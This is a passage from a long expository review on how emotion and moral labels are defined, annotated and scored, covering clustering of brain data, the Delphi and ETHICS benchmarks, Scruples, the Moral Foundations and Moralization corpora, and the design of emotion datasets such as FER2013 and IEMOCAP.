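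### How clustering can miss a real difference

Clustering groups data by its largest differences. An emotion might change brain activity consistently but less than the time of day or what the person had for breakfast does, and the clusters would then reflect those factors instead of the emotion. Azari and colleagues raise this possibility and accept that their results can't exclude it.

In an invented example, a company has 400 voicemail recordings made on two phones, with 100 angry and 100 sad recordings from each phone. Each recording is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis is loudness, which averages 50 decibels on one phone and 70 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 for each phone. The vertical axis is a score for how clipped the speech is, which averages +1 for angry recordings and −1 for sad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each emotion.

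A classifier trained on the labels learns to ignore loudness and output "angry" when the score is above zero. The angry average is one standard deviation above zero and the sad average is one below, so the classifier is right 84% of the time.

Without the labels, k-means divides the points into two groups so as to minimise the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its group. Grouping by phone gives an average of 3. Loudness contributes 1, and the clipped-speech score contributes 2 (1 from the variation within each emotion and 1 because each emotion's average lies one unit from the centre). Grouping by emotion gives 102, with 101 from loudness and 1 from the score. K-means therefore separates the phones, and each cluster is half angry and half sad, so the clusters match the emotion labels for 50% of the points, compared with 84% for a classifier.

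A mixture model with BIC does no better here. To separate the emotions it would need four clouds, one for each combination of phone and emotion. If all the clouds share one shape, going from two to four adds six adjustable numbers, namely two coordinates for each new centre and two new proportions. With 400 recordings, the BIC penalty for these is 6 × ln(400), or about 36 points. The fit improves by only about 8 points, plus a few by chance, because the angry and sad clouds overlap so much that together they look like one slightly flattened cloud. With 3,000 recordings, the improvement would be about 58 points and the penalty about 48, so four clouds would have the better BIC score and the model would separate the emotions.

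The clustering worked correctly. The phones are a real division in the data, but nobody at the company cares about it.

Azari and colleagues checked that their method could find categories in brain scans. They made artificial scans in which each of three categories activated its own regions, added random noise, and recovered clusters that matched the categories. Even when the signal was far weaker than in published scans, the match was 40%, against 33.3% by chance. Random noise only blurs groups, however, while the two phones create groups of their own, so the check doesn't answer the breakfast objection. But the objection itself weakens basic emotion theory, because if a person's breakfast affects the measurements more than fear does, then fear has only a minor influence on them and its fingerprint is faint at best.

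### Twenty-seven dimensions and no clusters

The video ratings came from Cowen and Keltner's *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), the basis for much of semantic space theory. Its 853 participants watched samples of the 2,185 videos, and between 9 and 17 people judged each video on the 34 emotion words. Cowen and Keltner concluded that the videos reliably evoked 27 kinds of experience. Many of these blended into one another, for instance from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, or from calmness to awe.

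The number 27 comes from a method called canonical correlation analysis. The method compares two sets of judgements of the same videos and finds the weighted combination of words on which the two sets agree best. It then finds further combinations, each independent of the earlier ones, until the agreement is no better than chance. Each combination with better-than-chance agreement counts as a dimension, a way in which the videos reliably differ.

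Barrett and three colleagues objected that this procedure confirms the categories researchers put in and doesn't discover any. They recommended a conventional rule that keeps a dimension only if it accounts for more variation than a single word does. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that their method estimates the number of dimensions from the data. They also argued that if people used a word like "awe" reliably but independently of every other word, the conventional rule would miss it, because its dimension would account for only that word's variation.

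Cowen and Keltner are right on the narrow point that they did not set the number 27 in advance. But their method could not have found more than 34 distinctions, or an experience missing from their list of words, and they had matched those words to the kinds of video they collected. So 27 is the number of distinctions that viewers reliably drew with these words among these videos. A set of videos with more quarrels and fewer landscapes might well give a different number.

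Azari and colleagues tried other methods on the same word ratings. One, designed to find topics in documents, showed no clear best number of groups up to 34. Another suggested five dimensions. The researchers conclude that the ratings may have no unambiguous structure.

The lack of separate groups is only weak evidence against semantic space theory, because dimensions don't have to produce clusters. Height and weight are two dimensions, but people don't fall into two clusters. Cowen and Keltner write that reported emotional experience is "neither simply clustered nor uniform", and they attribute the claim that emotions are clusters to discrete emotion theorists. The difference between five dimensions and Cowen and Keltner's 27 is a more direct disagreement. It arises largely because the method that produced five favours differences that run across many words, while their method also keeps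 small differences if raters agree on them.

Azari and colleagues also compare their figure of 41.6% with the original finding that 75% of the videos produced significant agreement on at least one emotion, but the two numbers measure different things. The 41.6% is the share of videos whose top word was also the top word for at least 2.9% of all videos, so it excludes videos with a rare emotion even if every viewer agreed on it.

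### Five viewers in a scanner

In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of five people as they watched 2,181 videos from the same library without sound. For each emotion word, the researchers trained models to predict the earlier viewers' ratings of a video from activity in 370 brain regions. For 31 of the 34 words, at least one region gave predictions that correlated significantly with the ratings in all five people. The exceptions were envy, contempt and guilt, which few of the videos evoked. The threshold for significance was a correlation of 0.095, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, though many predictions exceeded it.

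Horikawa and colleagues also used the predicted ratings to work out which of two videos a person had been watching. They were right 81.9% of the time using the 34 emotion words and 68.7% using the 14 scales, compared with 50% for guessing. Having more words than scales could explain the difference, so they repeated the test with random sets of 14 words and still got 75.4%. This is good evidence that the words capture something about the brain's response that valence, arousal and the other scales leave out.

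A classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence about feelings, because the ratings came from other people and nobody asked the five people in the scanner what they felt. A model could predict "fear" from brain activity that reflects the sight of a snake. To check for this, Horikawa and colleagues compared the emotion ratings with descriptions of what each video showed. In regions that combine information from several senses, the emotion ratings predicted activity better than the descriptions did. But they acknowledge that these regions may register that a landscape typically inspires awe, whether or not the viewer feels any.

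Horikawa and colleagues' third result was that brain activity formed clusters corresponding to emotion categories, with gradients between them. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* that the design of the analysis favoured this outcome. Horikawa and colleagues had set the number of clusters at 27 for every participant in their main analysis, and had included only the parts of the brain whose activity the emotion ratings predicted best. This is rather like choosing survey questions because they separate left-wing from right-wing voters, and then finding that voters form a left-wing and a right-wing cluster. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the predictions of ratings, which involved no clustering.

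Westlin and colleagues then clustered each person's whole-brain data separately, using BIC to select the number of clusters, which ranged from 11 to 14 per person. Because all five people had watched the same videos, the researchers could check whether videos in the same cluster for one person were also in the same cluster for another. The average overlap between two people's clusters was 7.3%. The clusters also shared almost no information with the emotion ratings, averaging 0.014 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Westlin and colleagues conclude that each person's brain activity had a reliable structure of its own.

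If the percentages are shares of a cluster's videos, the number of clusters guarantees an average overlap near 7% or 8%, however alike people are, so the 7.3% average doesn't show how much they differ. Suppose two people have the same 12 clusters. Each of the first person's clusters overlaps completely with one of the second's and not at all with the other 11, so the average overlap is 100% divided by 12, or 8.3%. The standard deviation is more informative. It would be about 28 percentage points if the clusters were identical, but it was 7.8, so the clusters did differ a lot between people. Some people were more alike than others, and four of the first participant's clusters shared over 40% of their videos with clusters of two other people.

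The evidence that the clusters were reliable has a similar weakness. Westlin and colleagues repeated the clustering of each person's data from ten different starting points and report an average Rand index of 0.85. The Rand index is the share of video pairs that two groupings treat alike, either by putting both videos in one cluster or by separating them. Two random groupings into 12 equal clusters would both join 1/144 of the pairs and both separate 121/144, giving an index of 0.85 by chance. The original index, which they cite, doesn't correct for this. They also fitted clouds in 279 dimensions. The full shape of each cloud takes 39,060 numbers to describe, and each cluster had on average fewer than 200 videos from which to estimate them. In these conditions a model can produce cleanly separated clusters from data that contain no clusters.

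Another result from Westlin and colleagues bears on the breakfast objection. Participants were scanned over eight sessions, and the clusters shared far more information with the session in which a person saw a video (0.188) than with any emotion rating (0.014 on average). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a session is a category and a rating is a number, and 0.188 is still low. But of everything they checked, the session came closest to explaining the clusters. A person's position in the scanner and alertness change from session to session, and these changes could easily hide a small effect of emotion.

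### Getting out what one puts in

Scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute between basic emotion theorists and constructionists, according to Northeastern Global News. In 2026 Barrett and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies by both camps in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they found that the models only reproduced assumptions and examples that the researchers had built in, and so could not settle the dispute. The field has not converged. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes a symposium at which four researchers, all using machine learning, gave different answers to whether emotions can be located in the brain.

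The argument is strongest on the choice of examples. Most studies use a few typical cases for each emotion, such as a snake for fear. The training data then leave out the fear of a man waiting for a biopsy result, so the classifier's success can't show that his fear has the same signature as fear of a snake.

A successful classifier does more than reproduce the researchers' labels, because choosing which labels to test doesn't guarantee that a classifier can predict them. When Azari and colleagues shuffled the labels in the heart study, accuracy was usually lower than with the real labels, although the program, measurements and list of words were the same. A classifier that beats this kind of comparison on data it hasn't seen has detected a real pattern, even if the pattern is only that people in a scanner respond differently to snakes and puppies.

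The argument also applies to constructionists. Westlin and colleagues expected people to vary, fitted a separate model to each person, and found variation. Nothing in their analysis favoured similarity among the five models, and separate models fitted to noisy data will differ even if the underlying brain responses are the same. They acknowledge this and say their analysis is only as valid as its assumptions. According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues propose to remedy the problem by analysing the same varied data under each of the competing theories and including voice, words and context.

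### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

A classifier's accuracy is stronger evidence that it detects an emotion when the test examples share only that emotion with the training examples. If a program learns to detect fear in people watching films and then detects it in different people remembering something frightening, it can't be relying on something specific to the films, such as the sight of snakes. Azari and colleagues point out that most studies vary the people or the type of material, but not both.

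*Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* reports that a classifier could tell above chance, from activity in a hearing region of the brain, which emotion people were seeing or hearing someone express. But the researchers found no pattern shared by faces, voices and bodies, which a study that used only ordinary accuracy scores could have missed. Two earlier experiments had found shared patterns, but their participants had been told to name the emotion, so the patterns may have come from choosing a word. All three experiments concern emotions that people perceive in others, and the same test is harder to set up for felt emotions.

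A classifier could pass such a test by recognising typical fear everywhere, and we still wouldn't know where anxiety becomes fear. Similarly, a program that reliably separates six-year-olds from twelve-year-olds gives no reason to divide children at any particular age in between. To find a boundary, researchers would need to measure many borderline cases and check whether the measurements change abruptly or smoothly between the two emotions.

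If clustering without labels kept sorting scans of different people in different laboratories into the same groups, and these groups matched "fear" and "anger", it would be hard to explain the result as a product of the researchers' vocabulary. Nobody has shown this in the data sets described here. That counts against a strong form of basic emotion theory, in which emotions dominate the body's response, but much less against a theory in which they affect it weakly or shade into one another. Larger samples from each person would narrow the possibilities, since in the voicemail example the emotions became visible at 3,000 recordings.

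For someone building a data set, the size of these effects matters more than their statistical significance. In Azari and colleagues' scanner study, the classifier chose among only three emotions and was wrong on 54% of trials. If it disagreed with an annotator, or with the person in the scanner, that would not be a good reason to change the label.

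## Deciding what a moral label refers to

Suppose Tom has promised to come to Priya's for dinner at seven. At half past six he texts to cancel because he would rather stay home and watch football. An annotator reads this description and labels it "wrong".

Philosophers disagree about what this label describes, or whether it describes anything. The question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what could make them true. The main metaethical theories are often compatible with the same label for Tom, but they differ on what would make it a mistake.

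### What "wrong" could record

Moral realists hold that some actions are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, the label "wrong" describes Tom's action, and it is mistaken if the action was not wrong. All the annotators can be mistaken at once, as most people in many societies once were about slavery. The builders of a data set have no independent source for the right answer, but they can still catch some errors, such as when two labels contradict each other or an annotator relied on a false belief about what happened.

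For relativists, "wrong" means roughly that the norms of some group forbid the action. If Tom's friends cancel on each other all the time and nobody minds, the label "wrong" is an error, however strongly the annotator disapproves. A majority of annotators can be mistaken because they come from a different group. They can also misjudge their own group's norms, for instance if each of them doesn't mind late cancellations but assumes that everyone else does. The group's basic norms can't be mistaken, however, and critics object that this makes every moral reformer wrong until the group accepts her view. The builders also have to say which group they mean, because moral judgments can differ between groups. Answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, varied between countries.

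Expressivists think the annotator is voicing disapproval, which is closer to booing than to reporting a fact. She can still click the wrong button, misread the text or answer insincerely. But if she understood the case and meant what she said, then on their view there is no further moral fact that her label fails to match. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn add that anyone can still call the majority wrong, which expresses disapproval of the majority's attitude. This allows moral criticism, but it doesn't give the builders a neutral way to test the labels.

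On a fourth account, the right label is the one people would give after reflection, when they know the facts and have made their views consistent. A majority can easily be mistaken by this standard, and the builders can partly check whether it is. They could tell the annotators that Priya had cooked all afternoon, or that Tom had just had bad news and used the football as an excuse, and ask again. But careful people may still disagree after reflection, in which case there may be several correct labels or none.

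### How late is too late?

Tom wrongs Priya if he cancels dinner at five to seven, with the food on the table, but not if he cancels a week ahead. Yet it is hard to believe that a single minute ever makes the difference, so the case has the same structure as the heap of grains.

Epistemicism is the view that a hidden sharp line exists, and Timothy Williamson is its best-known defender. On this view, Tom might wrong Priya if he cancels less than 4 hours and 12 minutes before dinner, but not if he cancels earlier. Every label would then be right or wrong, and annotators near the line would be guessing.

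Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line and that none of them is uniquely correct. Suppose any cut-off between one hour's and one day's notice is acceptable. A text at half past six is too late by every cut-off, and a text two days ahead is too late by none. A text at three in the afternoon is too late by some cut-offs but not others, so it is neither true nor false that Tom wronged Priya. A hard label for that case can't be right, and it makes no sense to mark a classifier down for failing to match it. The builders could add a "borderline" label, but annotators would then disagree about where the borderline cases begin.

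The third possibility is that truth comes in degrees. "Tom wronged Priya" might be true to degree 0.4 at three o'clock and 0.9 at six. The degree of truth is different from the seriousness of the wrong, since missing a friend's wedding is worse than missing her dinner even if both are fully wrong. It is also different from the share of votes. If ten annotators all think the statement is true to degree 0.6 but must choose yes or no, they may all say yes. Ten people with sharp but different standards could split six to four over the same case. A soft label records the share of votes, so builders need further evidence before treating it as a degree of truth.

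Many philosophers think words like "tall" are vague because speakers never settled exactly how to use them. Miriam Schoenfield has argued that a moral realist can't easily say the same about "wrong". If what is wrong doesn't depend on how people talk, then any blurred boundary between right and wrong would have to be a feature of morality itself. A relativist has less to explain, because a group's norms can fail to cover a borderline case such as a cancellation at three o'clock.

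Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi, the moral classifier from the first section, called practising drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, which they count as an inconsistency. But a system that answers in words has to draw a sharp line somewhere between noon and midnight, whichever account of vagueness is right. The better complaint is about where Delphi drew it, because drumming is no more disturbing at 12:30 than at 12:15.

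### ETHICS and the effect of leaving out disputes

ETHICS, a benchmark first released in 2020, avoids most borderline cases by design. It contains more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality, and researchers still use it, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Crowdworkers wrote the short everyday-morality scenarios, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat," and the longer ones come from Reddit. According to Jiang and colleagues, the builders chose scenarios that do not divide people and avoided subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

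This choice spares the builders from deciding between realism and expressivism, because a realist and an expressivist can both accept that it is wrong to poison a dog. But the choice also raises scores.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 scenarios, 95% of people would give the same verdict on 600 of them, and people would split 60 to 40 on the other 400. The builders label each scenario with the majority verdict of three randomly chosen annotators. In the clear cases, the label matches the verdict most people would give 99.3% of the time. In the disputed cases, the smaller side gets at least two of the three votes by chance 35% of the time. A perfect classifier, which always gives the verdict most people would give, therefore scores about 85% against these labels. If the builders drop the disputed cases, the same classifier scores 99%.

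The higher score is correct for clear cases, but it is a misleading guide to how the classifier will do on the questions people bring to it. People seldom need advice about clear cases, such as whether to poison a dog. A classifier trained only on clear cases has also not been trained to recognise disputed ones.

Scores on the parts of ETHICS aren't comparable with one another either, because the parts are scored differently. After further training on 100 examples from each part, Delphi's scores on the regular test sets were 81.0% for everyday morality and 49.6% for duties. The scoring could explain this gap. Duties questions come in groups of four near-identical scenarios, and a group counts as correct only if all four answers are. If errors were independent, a classifier that was right 84% of the time on single questions would get all four right about 50% of the time (0.84 to the fourth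 power).

### Scruples and the effect of keeping the votes

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) keeps the disagreements between voters. It collects 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from other users. There are five possible verdicts, shown here with their share of the votes in one sample: the author is wrong (29.8%), the other person is wrong (54.4%), everybody is wrong (4.8%), nobody is wrong (8.9%), or the reader needs more information (2.1%). In one story, the author shuts the door on a salesman before he can speak, and all seven voters said the salesman was wrong.

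Nobody trained these voters or gave them a definition of wrongness. The label is the share of votes for each verdict, and it describes how this forum reacted. The seven votes on the salesman may misrepresent the forum if those voters were unusual, and half of the stories have eight votes or fewer. The data set isn't meant to establish whether the salesman did anything wrong.

Since even a perfect classifier can't predict every vote, Lourie and colleagues estimated the best possible score. They imagined a classifier that gives the exact probability of each verdict among the forum's users, without information about how the particular voters voted. They scored it with the usual training penalty, averaged so that every story counts equally. A program that gives all five verdicts the same probability has a penalty of 1.61. The best model they tested had 1.03, and they estimated 0.74 for the perfect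 classifier. By that estimate, more than two thirds of the best model's penalty came from disagreement among the voters, which no model could have removed.

The models struggled with the full stories, but the best one did almost as well as people on a simpler test. Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from the stories, paired them at random, and asked crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.78, people scored 0.80, and the estimated ceiling was 0.85. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble with the full stories more because long stories are hard to follow than because the models lacked basic moral knowledge.

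These comparisons are easier partly because workers only have to decide which of two actions is less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. They may have thought that neither was wrong. The label records only the ranking, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that either action was wrong.

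### What went into Delphi's textbook

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues assembled from existing data sets. Nearly 1.45 million of its 1.67 million examples come from Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb such as "it's rude" to run a blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues made an average of about five examples from each rule by adding details of the situation, turning statements into questions, and reversing verdicts to produce false statements for Delphi to reject. The Norm Bank therefore contains far fewer separate human judgements than examples.

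The word "bad" also refers to different things in different parts of the Norm Bank. In the examples from Moral Stories, a worker received a norm and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it, so "bad" means that the action broke that norm. In the examples from Social Bias Frames, a collection of online posts, "bad" means that the post is offensive or lewd. A classifier trained on all these examples learns a mixture of these meanings, and its answer doesn't show which meaning it is using.

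Delphi's best-known score, 92.8%, is the average of two human evaluations in which three crowdworkers voted on whether each written answer was plausible. Its answers passed 91.2% of the time when it described an action freely, for example as "rude", and 94.3% of the time when it agreed or disagreed with a moral statement. This test is more lenient than matching a stored label, since "it's rude" and "it's inconsiderate" can both be plausible for the same action.

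Delphi classified actions as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual), and its answers matched the stored labels 80.4% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues merged good with discretionary, the score rose to 93.5%, so about two thirds of the errors were confusions between those two categories. They defend the merger with the example of eating apples, which is good for you but carries little moral weight. The merger is reasonable if the aim is to detect condemnation, but it removes the boundary where Delphi made most of its errors, and a reader who sees only the higher score wouldn't know that.

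### The dispute over Delphi

Jiang and colleagues put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, they first billed it as a "moral machine", and visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and visitors later had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argued in *A word on machine ethics* that, besides giving bad answers, Delphi presented averages of people's opinions as moral verdicts. Such an average measures only what those people think, but a user who typed in an action read "it's wrong", with no mention of who thought so or how many disagreed. On this view, Delphi's answers amounted to instructions about what to do, whatever its makers intended.

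Jiang and colleagues reply that anyone can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and published the most common answers by country, and nobody accuses its staff of telling people what is right. The comparison works for the Norm Bank, which anyone can study as a record of opinion. It works less well for the website, because a survey reports what percentage of people in a given country gave an answer, and Delphi left out both the percentage and the country. Its answers would have described opinion if they had been worded like "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude."

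The reply also doesn't cover answers that describe an opinion almost nobody holds. Delphi labeled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs". Hardly any of its crowdworkers can have believed that, so the answer is also wrong as a description of their opinions. A better classifier might correct such errors, but it would still present people's opinions as moral verdicts.

Elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues took a moral position themselves. They tested Delphi on statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed in 1.3% of cases. With "should have" instead of "have", disagreement fell to 0.2%, possibly because "have" can also describe the rights people enjoy in practice. If the ground truth were what crowdworkers think, the researchers would have had to ask them before calling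 any answer biased. They acknowledge that they imposed a moral standard from above in this test.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues made more careful claims in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They say that the system predicts the judgements of US participants, mostly educated and white. The 2021 preprint had described Delphi as predicting "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, whereas the journal version describes a match with crowdworkers' labels. It also says that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on how to live. Jiang and colleagues thus concede much of what Talat and colleagues wanted, although they still write of a "moral sense" that machines should learn from "moral textbooks".

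Jiang and colleagues base their approach on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people with no personal stake in the outcome. The Norm Bank mostly contains what crowdworkers wrote for pay, so it is closer to a record of first reactions than to one of considered judgements.

Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct judgements about cases. Jiang and colleagues tried this by combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and causing pain. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme questions that users had asked and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. If the labels record what crowdworkers think and the aim is to predict them, the fall means the rules made Delphi worse at the task. If the labels are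 fallible evidence about right and wrong, some of the fall could come from the rules correcting crowdworkers' mistakes, but the scores can't show whether it does.

### Can a benchmark avoid metaethics?

Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argued in a 2022 paper, *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical a machine is. A benchmark needs correct answers. Its builders can call an answer morally correct only if they assume either that there are moral truths and they know them, or that correctness is relative to somebody's standards. Both assumptions are metaethical positions, which benchmark builders rarely defend. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because that forces researchers to say whose values they mean.

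The argument succeeds against anyone who treats a high score on ETHICS as proof that a machine is ethical, but it has less force against someone who only claims to predict a group's verdicts. Lourie and colleagues can be right or wrong about how a Reddit forum will vote without any theory of what makes an action wrong. *JETHICS* (2025), which presents a Japanese data set of this type, makes a similarly narrow claim and warns that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model understands Japanese morality or is morally appropriate.

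Realists can also object to the recommendation, because they think a group's values can be mistaken, so a benchmark of those values doesn't measure what realists care about. Still, the builders can check whether they have described a group's values correctly, and they have no comparable way to check whether those values are right.

Clear cases offer a partial way around the dispute. If every serious moral theory condemns an action, builders can include it in a benchmark without deciding which theory is true. Agreement between theories is also better evidence than agreement between annotators from one country at one time. Jiang and colleagues mention that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world, and a benchmark built then from ordinary opinion might well have labelled it acceptable.

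### Detecting moral language

Some moral labels identify the moral concerns a text expresses rather than judge an action. For the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 23 trained annotators labeled 33,686 tweets on seven subjects in this way. The labels come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity (or sanctity) and degradation. A tweet can have several labels or be marked as non-moral.

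Under these instructions, an annotator who supports a border policy should still mark "care" on a tweet whose writer is heartbroken that the policy separates children from their parents. The label concerns what the tweet expresses, so a realist and an expressivist can use it in the same way. Like an emotion label, it can be wrong because the annotator misread the writer. Annotators were therefore told to pick up weak moral signals without speculating about what the writer had in mind.

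Even so, the annotators often disagreed. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, report agreement from 0.71 for care down to 0.52 for authority, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means that two annotators agree half the time. A score of 0.52 means they agreed about 76% of the time, which is little more than they might have by chance. *Learning Moral Diversity*, which uses a slightly larger version of the corpus, reports that 14% of annotations mark authority. Two people who each marked a random 14% of tweets would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tweets that neither had marked.

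The label treated as correct for a tweet also depends on how researchers combine the annotations. If one of four annotators marks purity, a majority rule records no purity, but some researchers record any foundation that at least one annotator marked. Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier comparison of people and language models because its strict majority rule left out the more nuanced and ambiguous tweets. As with ETHICS, readers can then learn little from the score about cases where people disagree.

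In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) distinguish moral vocabulary from moral argument. They define a moralization as a passage that uses a moral value to support a demand. The demand may be implicit, as in a complaint that women earn less than men even though the constitution guarantees equality. They searched German newspapers, parliamentary debates and other texts for about 3,000 words that often signal morality, and collected 11,503 passages. One of their illustrations is an attack on a mayor who keeps quiet about child poverty while promoting prestige projects. Another describes researchers who collected data on child poverty. Only the first is a moralization, although both mention child poverty.

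Two annotators with a background in linguistics sorted each passage, and an expert settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. But when three experts rechecked the test passages labeled "neutral", they found 278 that were moralizations. Becker and colleagues could call these labels errors because they had a definition to check them against. They did not recheck the training passages this way, so a classifier trained on those passages would learn a stricter standard for what counts as a moralization than the one used to test it.

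Becker and colleagues label moralizations without judging whether they are justified. One of their examples, the claim that immigrants take jobs from hardworking citizens and undermine "our values", is a moralization whether or not it is true or decent. Another is the claim that we should all stop eating meat because it causes animals unnecessary suffering. A program that detects moralizations should flag that sentence but not "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", which contains no demand, so a moderator who used it to look for cruelty to animals would mostly find protests against cruelty.

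## Choosing the emotion label set and writing the instructions

The Moralization Corpus has a written definition of moralization, which let its builders find errors in their own labels. Emotion data sets also have written definitions, but these differ from one data set to the next. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short texts in 28 languages, gives the complaint "Why is the internet so slow today?!" as an example of anger. An annotator using the GoEmotions definitions would probably choose annoyance, which Demszky and colleagues define as mild anger or irritation. *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008), about twelve hours of recorded conversations between actors, has a separate category for frustration. A classifier trained on one of these data sets could therefore be marked wrong on another even when it has identified the emotion correctly by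 the definitions it was trained on.

A fourth data set, FER2013, consists of 35,887 small photographs of faces. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013) describe in *Challenges in Representation Learning* how they made it for a programming contest. The four data sets differ in almost every design choice.

| | FER2013 | IEMOCAP | GoEmotions | BRIGHTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose emotion | Person pictured | Actor, as observers see it | Writer | Speaker, as most people would judge |
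| Format | One of 7 categories | 9 categories and three 1–5 scales | 27 emotions, several allowed | 6 emotions, each rated 0–3 |
| Context shown | Cropped face | Video, sound and earlier turns | Comment alone | Short text |
| If no emotion fits | Neutral | Neutral, or "other" in own words | Neutral, or a "difficult" box | Neutral |

### Whose emotion the label describes

The BRIGHTER guidelines include the sentence "An earthquake today killed hundreds of people in my home town." The writer may feel grief, the people in the town felt fear, and a reader abroad may feel pity. If the instructions don't specify whose emotion to label, annotators will answer different questions, and their disagreement will look like vagueness in the emotion words. Specifying the person removes this confusion, but annotators must still decide how upset someone must be to count as afraid.

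Muhammad and colleagues define their target as the emotion that most people think the speaker might have felt. By that definition, an annotator who disagrees with everyone else is always wrong, whereas a basic emotion theorist would allow that she might be the only one who is right. The guidelines are looser and refer to emotions "expressed in a text". Their example of high anger is a story in which someone fires a shotgun through a door and kills the man who knocked. Any anger in that story is the shooter's, and the narrator may be horrified. An annotator who learned from this example might well label the characters' emotions rather than the speaker's.

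Fiction makes the choice harder. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. A passage can name an emotion, imply what the old man feels, or move the reader while he feels nothing in particular. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) point out that guidelines rarely specify which of these to label.

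When a dataset uses filmed people, its builders can ask them to label their own emotions. Six of the IEMOCAP actors labelled their own improvised scenes, and their labels matched the observers' majority 60% of the time on average, ranging from 44% to 79%. Individual observers matched it 79% of the time, but the comparison favours them because their own votes helped to form that majority. The actors also knew which emotion each scene was meant to bring out. Even so, the gap is large enough that choosing actors' labels over observers' would change many labels. Observers' labels suit an animator whose film character has to look angry to an audience, but are less suitable for a program meant to detect distress that people hide.

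### One word from a short list

In the simplest format, annotators choose one of a few categories. *Labels and Emotions* (Campolo, 2026) traces how this format passed from psychology into machine learning. For a study published in 1969, Ekman and two colleagues started with 3,000 posed photographs and selected those they thought showed one pure emotion. People from several cultures then matched each photograph to one of six words. Campolo argues that this experiment already had the form of a machine-learning task, with a picture as the input and a word from a fixed list as the output.

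In 1992, Ekman and several computer scientists reported on a workshop about automating the analysis of faces. Coding one minute of facial movement by hand took about an hour. They described a neural network that would turn the 900 pixels of a small image into a label, and repeatedly called for a large shared database to train such systems. Researchers later built such databases, some with spontaneous expressions. But Ekman's 1969 selection had excluded blends before anyone was asked to label a face, so the labeling results couldn't show how common blends are.

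FER2013's builders searched Google for images using 184 emotion words such as "blissful" and "enraged", combined with words for gender, age or ethnicity. People rejected images that didn't fit, and the contest organisers then sorted the search words into seven labels borrowed from an older collection of faces. This is an inexpensive way to collect faces outside a laboratory, but nobody asked the people in the pictures what they felt. It also produced uneven categories, with 8,989 happy faces and only 547 disgusted ones.

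In a small test, people matched the FER2013 labels about 65% of the time. They scored 68% on 1,500 photographs of laboratory members who had been told which emotion to act. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that errors in the FER2013 labels don't make the task much harder for people. The results also show that a face and a list of seven words are often not enough for people to identify even an emotion that someone is trying to convey, though the laboratory members may just have acted the emotions poorly. The winning program matched 71.2% of the labels. It had trained on thousands of labels produced by the same searches, so it may have learned some patterns in the search engine's results as well as how people look when they are angry.

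*Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) describes FER+, a new set of labels for the same photographs. Ten people each chose one of eight categories per face, and FER+ keeps all ten answers. On 10,000 of the images, the majority of three people matched the majority of all ten only 46% of the time, compared with more than 80% for seven people. A hard label from three people may therefore depend heavily on which three people gave it. A label from one annotator is riskier still, and each image in AffectNet, another large collection of faces, had only one. When Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, had 13 people relabel some of its difficult faces, the labels shifted towards neutral and happy.

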